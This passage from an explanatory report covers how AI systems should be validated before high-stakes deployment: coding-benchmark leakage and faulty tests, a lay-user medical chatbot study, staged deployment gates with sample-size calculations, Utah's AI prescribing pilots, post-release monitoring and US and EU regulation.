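OpenAI had used its GPT-5 model to question three others about each task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from the identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

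These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. One clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. Over the previous six months, the best published score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by luck or good guesses, but an effect of this size could hide six months of progress or be mistaken for it.

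The tasks seemed impossible because many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious problems in 82 (59.4%). Some tests rejected working fixes because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers reviewed only tasks the model had often failed. But even if every other task was sound, 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though the page still gives an earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

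Leakage and faulty tests make each other worse. A model that has seen the original repair can reproduce the required name and pass, while one that writes an equally good fix from scratch fails if it uses a different name. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that, on another coding benchmark, groups of tests that depended on a name missing from the instructions failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups that did not. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the models, so a benchmark can rank models fairly even when its absolute scores are wrong.

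OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

A fair test can still measure the wrong thing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. Maintainers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the automatic tests don't check.

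Benchmark designers now try to keep tasks out of training data. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new tasks and published only 24. The best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.3% and 63.7%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 80.9% above, because Pigott deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for current models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) suggests publishing a second score for any cleaner subset of a benchmark. A large gap between the two scores would suggest leakage, although the clean tasks might be harder.

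### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help ordinary people. The study used ten descriptions of medical situations and asked 1,298 people in the UK what the underlying condition might be and what to do about it. Randomly chosen participants had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used other sources of information.

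People using the models did not match the models' exam results. In their summary of the study, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), the team read 30 of the conversations closely and found that users often left out important facts or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

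A good model can give poor results this way. Suppose a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts, and 30% of the time when some are missing. If half of the users supply all the facts, the model is right 62.5% of the time. If users then accept only 80% of its correct answers, they get the right condition from the model 50% of the time. Exam questions supply all the facts, so an exam measures only the 95% accuracy.

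The three models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants also read about invented patients rather than describing their own symptoms, which could make the task easier or harder. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, but much better evidence that an exam score cannot replace a test with real users. Relying on the score alone is similar to judging a breath test without the staff who will operate it.

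### Where language models differ from breath tests

Language models are trained on vastly more data than any breath study can collect, which should reduce some of the failures. A model trained on millions of medical texts from many countries is less likely to depend on the quirks of one small group or one hospital. But more data does not remove confounding, and Zech's X-ray models had that problem even with more than 100,000 images. The more of the internet a company collects, the more likely it is also to collect the test questions.

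Leakage is also harder to define for a language model. Remembering a particular patient's breath never helps a model diagnose somebody new. But GPT-5.2 solved one of the coding tasks using what it knew about the release notes for Django, a web framework, and a programmer who uses Django would want it to know them. That knowledge is a problem only when someone uses the score to predict how the model will handle code it has never seen. Errors in coding benchmarks can also either raise scores, through leakage, or lower them, through faulty tests, whereas most of the faults in breath studies made the breath tests look better than they were.

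A breath researcher can check for leakage by listing every sample and showing which side of the split it was on. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial language model because they don't have the list of training documents, and even the developer may struggle to find every paraphrase or translation of a test question. The alternative is to prompt the model, as OpenAI did, and see whether it reproduces the answer. If it does, the answer was almost certainly in its training data, but a model that doesn't reproduce the answer may still have learned from it.

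Language models differ most in having no single intended population. The designers of a lung-cancer breath test can say who should take it and recruit those people at another hospital. The same language model may repair software for one person and answer another's question about chest pain, and no sample of users or tasks represents everything it does. A high coding score is weak evidence that its medical advice is good. The difficulty mostly disappears once someone chooses a specific use. A hospital that wants a chatbot to advise callers on whether to come in can define its callers, record what happens to them and test the chatbot on people whose data was not used to develop it, much as it would test an eNose.

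## What to require before a high-stakes AI system is deployed

A hospital, company or government can check an AI system for these failures in a fixed order, starting with the checks that need the fewest resources. The table lists eight gates, each with the kind of evidence required and a result, set in advance, that stops the project.

| Gate | Evidence to demand | Result that stops the project |
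|---|---|---|
| 1. Written intended use | Who takes the test, where, what each result leads to, and the worst acceptable error rates | Nobody will commit to error rates in writing |
| 2. Audit of data and splits | The split file, the full code and repeated runs with shuffled diagnoses | One person's samples are on both sides, the shuffled runs average well above chance, or the room or date predicts the diagnosis as well as the system does |
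| 3. Simple baseline | Scores for the system and a simpler rule on the same people | The system adds too little to justify its cost |
| 4. Held-out sites and later dates | Separate results for each site and period not used in training | Any site falls below a stated floor |
| 5. Prospective trial of the locked model | New patients, recruited and tested by people independent of the developer | The lower confidence limit is below the minimum |
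| 6. Silent trial | Outputs recorded during ordinary care but hidden from staff | Too many failed measurements or alerts, or a clear drop in accuracy |
| 7. Limited release | Human review of every output, then of a sample | Serious harm, or more errors than the stated limit |
| 8. Monitoring | Regular checks against the true outcome, and a named person who can switch the system off | The error count reaches a stated trigger |

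The first three gates use documents and data the developer already has, so a flawed project can end before anyone recruits a new patient. Passing them also makes later results easier to interpret. A failed live trial often leaves the cause unclear, as the Dutch government found with the SpiroNose.

The same gates work for any system whose decisions someone can later check. For software that renews prescriptions, approving an unsafe request is the equivalent of missing an infection. The more harm an error can do, the more evidence each gate needs. A tool that suggests acne creams needs a smaller trial than one that sends possible cancer patients home without a scan.

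### From the intended use to a pass mark

A useful statement of intended use is specific enough to calculate with. Suppose a health service wants a breath test for visitors to public testing sites, where 4% of people are infected. Those with a negative result may leave, and everyone else has a PCR test. If the service will accept at most 8 missed infections per 1,000 visitors, of whom 40 are infected, then

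minimum sensitivity = 1 − 8/40 = 80%.

The laboratory's capacity determines the minimum specificity. If it can process 200 PCR tests per 1,000 visitors and 36 of them go to infected people, the breath test can flag at most 164 of the 960 uninfected people, so its specificity must be at least 83%. These requirements change with the setting. If 8% of visitors were infected, the same limit of 8 misses would require a sensitivity of 90%, so a test that is acceptable when few visitors are infected might not be acceptable in an outbreak.

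The comparison with a simple baseline needs one more decision in advance, which is how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the net benefit per 1,000 people is

cases found − (false alarms / 9).

If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, a breath test that finds 36 cases and raises 164 false alarms has a net benefit of 17.8 (36 − 164/9). A questionnaire that finds 30 cases and raises 90 false alarms has a net benefit of 20, so it is the better choice. If a missed case were 19 times as bad, the breath test would have the higher net benefit, 27.4 against 25.3. A developer who chooses this weight after seeing the results can often make either test look better.

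### How many people a validation study needs

When researchers measure a share *p* in *n* people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] on either side. Calling that distance *d* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*².

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 people with the disease, or about 140. At a prevalence of 4%, finding that many means testing about 140 / 0.04 = 3,500 people.

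A sample of 3,500 people might, by chance, include only 120 with the disease. A team that wants a 90% chance of reaching 140 should plan for about 3,900 people, or keep recruiting until the 140th case. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. The 3,360 people without the disease are already enough to estimate specificity to within about one percentage point.

Taking the 140 patients from a hospital ward would be much quicker, but it would bring back the confounding that consecutive recruitment avoids.

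Many breath studies are far smaller than this. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report for their pneumonia test fit a test set of 13 people, seven with pneumonia and six without. Each of their eight algorithms was right for 10 or 11 of the 13, so the best and worst differed by one patient. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 13 runs from 46% to 95%. Even if an algorithm had found all seven pneumonia cases, the lower limit for its sensitivity would have been 59%. Chen and colleagues advise testing more people in different hospitals before clinical use.

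### Using the lower confidence limit

If a test must have a sensitivity of at least 80%, it is safer to require that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval from the trial be above 80% than to accept any score of 80% or more. Under the looser rule, a test whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% would pass about half the time, and a worse one could pass by luck. With 140 diseased people in the trial, the stricter rule means finding at least 122 of them, or 87%.

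| True sensitivity | Chance of scoring 80% or more | Chance that the lower limit is above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 55% | 2% |
| 85% | 96% | 28% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 89% |

Under the stricter rule, a test with a true sensitivity of 85% would fail nearly three times in four, even though it is good enough for the stated use (third row). To give it a 90% chance of passing, the trial would need over 600 diseased people. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can raise a good test's chance of passing by running a larger trial. That seems right when an error could seriously harm someone.

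A bad test also fails quickly. The rule allows 18 misses, so the trial can stop at the 19th. If the true sensitivity is 65%, the 19th miss will come after testing about 54 diseased people on average, or roughly 1,350 visitors instead of 3,500.

### Setting a floor for the worst site

Suppose the 140 diseased people come equally from five sites. The test finds 27 of the 28 cases at each of four sites but only 16 of 28 at the fifth. The total, 124 of 140, passes, so a rule based only on the total would approve the test everywhere, including at the fifth site.

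Applying the full rule at each site would be too strict. At a site with 28 cases, the test would have to detect at least 27 for the site's lower limit to be above 80%. A test with a true sensitivity of 90% would do this at a given site only 22% of the time, and would almost never do it at all five.

Some variation between sites is due to chance. If the true sensitivity were 90% at all five, the worst site would still find only about 83% of its cases on average, so a workable floor has to be lower than that. The plan could require stopping the project if any site finds fewer than 21 of its 28 cases, or 75%. A test that is 90% sensitive everywhere would fall below this floor at one or more sites in only about 2.5% of trials. The floor would catch a site where sensitivity had dropped to 60% in 92% of trials, but one where it had dropped to 70% in only 64%.

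A similar floor should apply to specificity, which is much easier to measure because each site has over 600 people without the disease.

### Locking the model and running it silently

Before the prospective trial, the developer can deposit a cryptographic hash of the model, its preprocessing code and its cut-off. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the string. If the hash is the same at the end of the trial, nobody has altered the model. A hospital can't do this with a model that runs on a supplier's servers, but it can log the version number and send the same set of reference cases every day to see whether the answers change.

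Independence means the developer can train staff and repair devices but doesn't choose the patients, hold the diagnoses or decide which results to exclude. The trial plan must also specify how to handle failed measurements. Suppose 10 of 140 infected people give unusable samples and the test flags 122 of the other 130. Leaving out the failures gives a sensitivity of 94%. If the testing site sends those 10 people home, the true figure is 122 of 140, or 87%. If it sends them for a PCR test instead, they count as flagged, but so do all the uninfected people with unusable samples, which lowers specificity.

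The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs during ordinary care and records its outputs without showing them to staff or patients. The outputs therefore can't influence the treatment, or the diagnosis that researchers later use to judge them. Dutta and colleagues tested the revised Epic sepsis model this way.

Silent running also reveals practical faults that a research team might work around, such as missing data, unusable samples and scores that arrive after the doctor has acted. Staff can count how many alerts each nurse would have received per shift. At a clinic with 50 patients a day, reaching 3,500 people takes 14 weeks, and a system with seasonal drift needs longer.

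A silent trial can't show how people will respond to a system's outputs, because nobody acts on them. A chatbot is harder to run silently because its questions shape what the patient says next. The closest substitute is probably to have it draft an answer to each patient message and show the nurse the draft only after the nurse has replied.

### Limited release in Utah

Utah is running several staged releases of AI that prescribes medicines. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive specific state rules for a year so a company can test a system under supervision. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, puts the starting price at $4.99 a month.

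ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

There are too few patients to rule out uncommon harms. If no serious harm occurs in *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Most of the protection comes from the AI's narrow scope. The AI treats only adults whose acne is not severe, offers only creams and other topical treatments, and must choose from preapproved options.

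The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds some useful safeguards. Any change to the safety protocol needs written approval signed by all parties. The company cannot disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs, and it may give anonymised data to outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Another Utah pilot tests Legion's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, that AI must agree with doctors on over 98% of the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews in advance, and then on over 99% of the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. Monthly random samples follow. Nolla's 96% would miss both thresholds, though choosing a new treatment leaves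 more room for disagreement than renewing an old one.

Fixing the thresholds in advance is good practice, but agreement is a weak measure when most requests are easy. If a doctor would refuse 1% of requests, software that approved everything would agree with the doctor 99% of the time. It would pass the first threshold about nine times in ten and the second almost half the time. Legion's AI must also refer suicidal, pregnant and manic patients to a clinician, so it doesn't approve everything, but nobody could prove that from the agreement rate alone.

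A better measure is the share of unsafe requests that the AI stops. At a refusal rate of 1%, the 1,250 reviewed requests would include only about 12 unsafe ones, and even if the AI stopped all 12, the lower confidence limit would be 74%. The state could add invented requests that a safe system should refuse. If the AI stopped 60 out of 60, the lower limit would be 94%, at least for requests like the invented ones.

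Reviewers can also agree too readily with the AI when they see its answer first. Having doctors decide a random share of cases before seeing the AI's answer would measure this. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians in its earliest prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors who agree on easy renewals can still both miss a dangerous one.

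In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which renews nearly 200 common medicines. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That is a fair reason to continue the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should move to the next one, where patients can receive the medicine before a doctor has looked at the request.

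About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic, in its own analyses, rated the disagreements between its AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. The state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

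### Monitoring with a trigger for withdrawal

Once a system is in general use, its errors become harder to see. A person whom a breath test wrongly clears usually doesn't get a second test, so someone has to check a random sample of negative results.

At the earlier testing sites, with 4% of visitors infected and a test with 90% sensitivity and 83% specificity, about 800 of every 1,000 visitors would test negative, and about 4 of those 800 would be infected. If staff gave a PCR test to a random tenth of the people who tested negative, they would find about 4 missed infections per 10,000 visitors. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, they would find about 12. It would be reasonable to suspend the test if PCR confirmed 9 or more missed infections among the last 10,000 visitors. A test with 90% sensitivity would reach that threshold about 2% of the time, and a test with 70% sensitivity about 85% of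 the time.

This is slow. By the time 10,000 visitors have passed through, the failing test will have cleared about 120 infected people. Checking every negative result in the first weeks gives an answer ten times as fast. Several sites can also pool their counts, although this can hide a failure at one of them.

Indirect signs of a problem can appear even sooner. The test should flag about 20% of visitors, and among 1,000 visitors chance would rarely move that share by more than 2.5 percentage points. If it jumps to 25%, staff can notice within days without any PCR results. The share of failed measurements and the sensors' response to a reference gas are also worth tracking. A change in any of these is a good reason to pause and run more checks, though it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, since an outbreak would also raise the share of positives.

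The plan should specify who can suspend the system and what staff will use in its place, because a clinic with no alternative ready may keep using a failing test. The trigger for suspension shouldn't depend on why the test is failing. Even if the cause may be user error, the clinic should suspend the test, and staff can investigate afterward.

### Updates and local fine-tuning

Changing a model can cure one failure and cause another, so each change requires some gates to be repeated.

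| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New cut-off or recalibrated risks | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration in local patients not used to set them |
| Fine-tuning on local patients | Accuracy in other local patients, followed by a silent trial at that site |
| Retraining on more data | The data audit, all the earlier sites and a new group of patients |
| New sensors or a new device | The same people on the old and new devices, followed by a silent trial |
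| New kind of patient or new use | Everything, starting with the written intended use |
| New underlying language model | A fixed set of cases, a silent trial where possible, and limited release with full review |

Fine-tuning gives each hospital its own version of the model. A multicentre trial can show that the tuning procedure usually works, but each hospital still has to test its own version, because tuning on ten unrepresentative local patients could make the model worse.

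Comparing two versions on the same patients is efficient because only the cases where they differ matter. Suppose the new version finds 9 infections that the old one missed and misses 3 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so the developer would need more cases before claiming an improvement. Reusing one test set for every update also gradually turns it into training data, so some of the patients should be new each time.

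Under US law, a medical device company can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider specified in its original assessment. Both give developers a reason to decide early what tests an update must pass. A plan to retrain on any new data without stating those tests would defeat the purpose.

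### Reporting guidelines and the law

Three guidelines cover much of the evidence that the gates require. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items to report in studies that develop or test a prediction model. STARD-AI (2025) lists 40 for studies of diagnostic accuracy, including where the data came from and how researchers divided them. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge a study, with 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it.

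None of these reporting guidelines sets a minimum accuracy. A paper can follow STARD-AI fully and report a sensitivity of 40%. A hospital can use the guidelines to find out what a study did, but it still needs to set its own minimum.

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends independent test data, results for different groups of patients and, for some devices, a monitoring plan, but FDA guidance is not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the financial year that began in October 2026.

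Requirements for systems that generate text are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". Exam questions alone would be a poor test of competence, since people did badly when using chatbots that pass medical exams.

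Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. The state's agreement leaves the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should write specific rules for AI that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He wants these models neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Such rules could also matter for fine-tuned systems if a hospital's changes make a company's product partly the hospital's own.

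In the European Union, a diagnostic test that analyses a sample outside the body comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. The manufacturer must show that the substance or pattern measured is linked to the disease, that the device measures it reliably, and that the results are accurate in the intended patients. The first requirement may be hard for an eNose to meet, because it doesn't identify particular compounds. Software that isn't an in vitro test comes under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale.

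The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The data must represent the people and places where the system will be used, and the provider must ensure human oversight, keep logs and monitor the system after sale. The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied these duties to such devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would no longer apply directly. A developer should plan from the current legal text instead of the 2024 timetable. Meeting these duties would satisfy parts of several gates, but the Act sets no minimum sensitivity either.

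### Cost, delay and the harm of waiting

The strongest argument against a long series of gates is that patients can suffer while they wait. Medical Economics (2026) reports Doctronic's argument that someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills and can't see a doctor for three weeks may skip doses and risk a stroke. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost and side effects, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. Even so, where people can't get care, the AI should be compared with the care they actually receive, which may be none.

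A rough calculation shows when a trial is worth the delay. Let *q* be the chance that the system works, *B* the number of people it would help per week if it does, and *H* the number it would harm per week if it doesn't. A trial takes *W* weeks. Without a trial, a failing system would stay in use for *D* weeks before anyone withdrew it. If the trial would reliably detect a failure, waiting is better when

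(1 − *q*) × *H* × *D* > *q* × *B* × *W*.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, *B* and *H* are both 10, and the trial takes 14 weeks. If a failing system would go unnoticed for a year, skipping the trial would harm 0.3 × 10 × 52 = 156 people on average. Waiting would deprive 0.7 × 10 × 14 = 98 people of the benefit on average, so the trial is worth running. If monitoring would detect the failure within 8 weeks, skipping the trial would harm 0.3 × 10 × 8 = 24 people on average, so an early release is better.

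Good monitoring can therefore replace some testing before release, but only where errors are discovered quickly. At one clinic with 50 visitors a day, reaching the earlier trigger of 9 misses would take 40 weeks of data, and an expected 120 people would be harmed. A cancer test could take years, because a missed tumour may not be diagnosed for a long time. The case for early release is much stronger for Utah's renewals, where a doctor can review a decision the next day.

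Strict requirements may also favour established companies, because a large manufacturer can pay for 3,500 participants more easily than a university group can. Public funding for shared test sites would reduce this problem and provide the independence that the prospective trial needs.

Some methodologists argue, with good reason, that no external validation can settle whether a model works, because the next hospital will differ from the last. If a model's true sensitivity averages 90% across hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly one hospital in 40 will be below 80%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, about one in six will be. In either case, a trial at five sites may include no hospital below 80%.

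This is a reason to add local tests to the external trial, but a local test is usually too small to rely on alone. The worst-site rule needs 28 cases, which at 4% prevalence means testing about 700 people, or everyone who visits the same clinic in 14 days. A test with a sensitivity of only 70% everywhere would pass that check at about a third of hospitals, which might then keep using it. A multicentre trial with 140 cases would almost certainly have rejected it first. Once a system has passed such a trial, the 700-person check is a cheap way for each new hospital to find out whether it is one of the exceptions, and it can be repeated after a change of season, device or patients.
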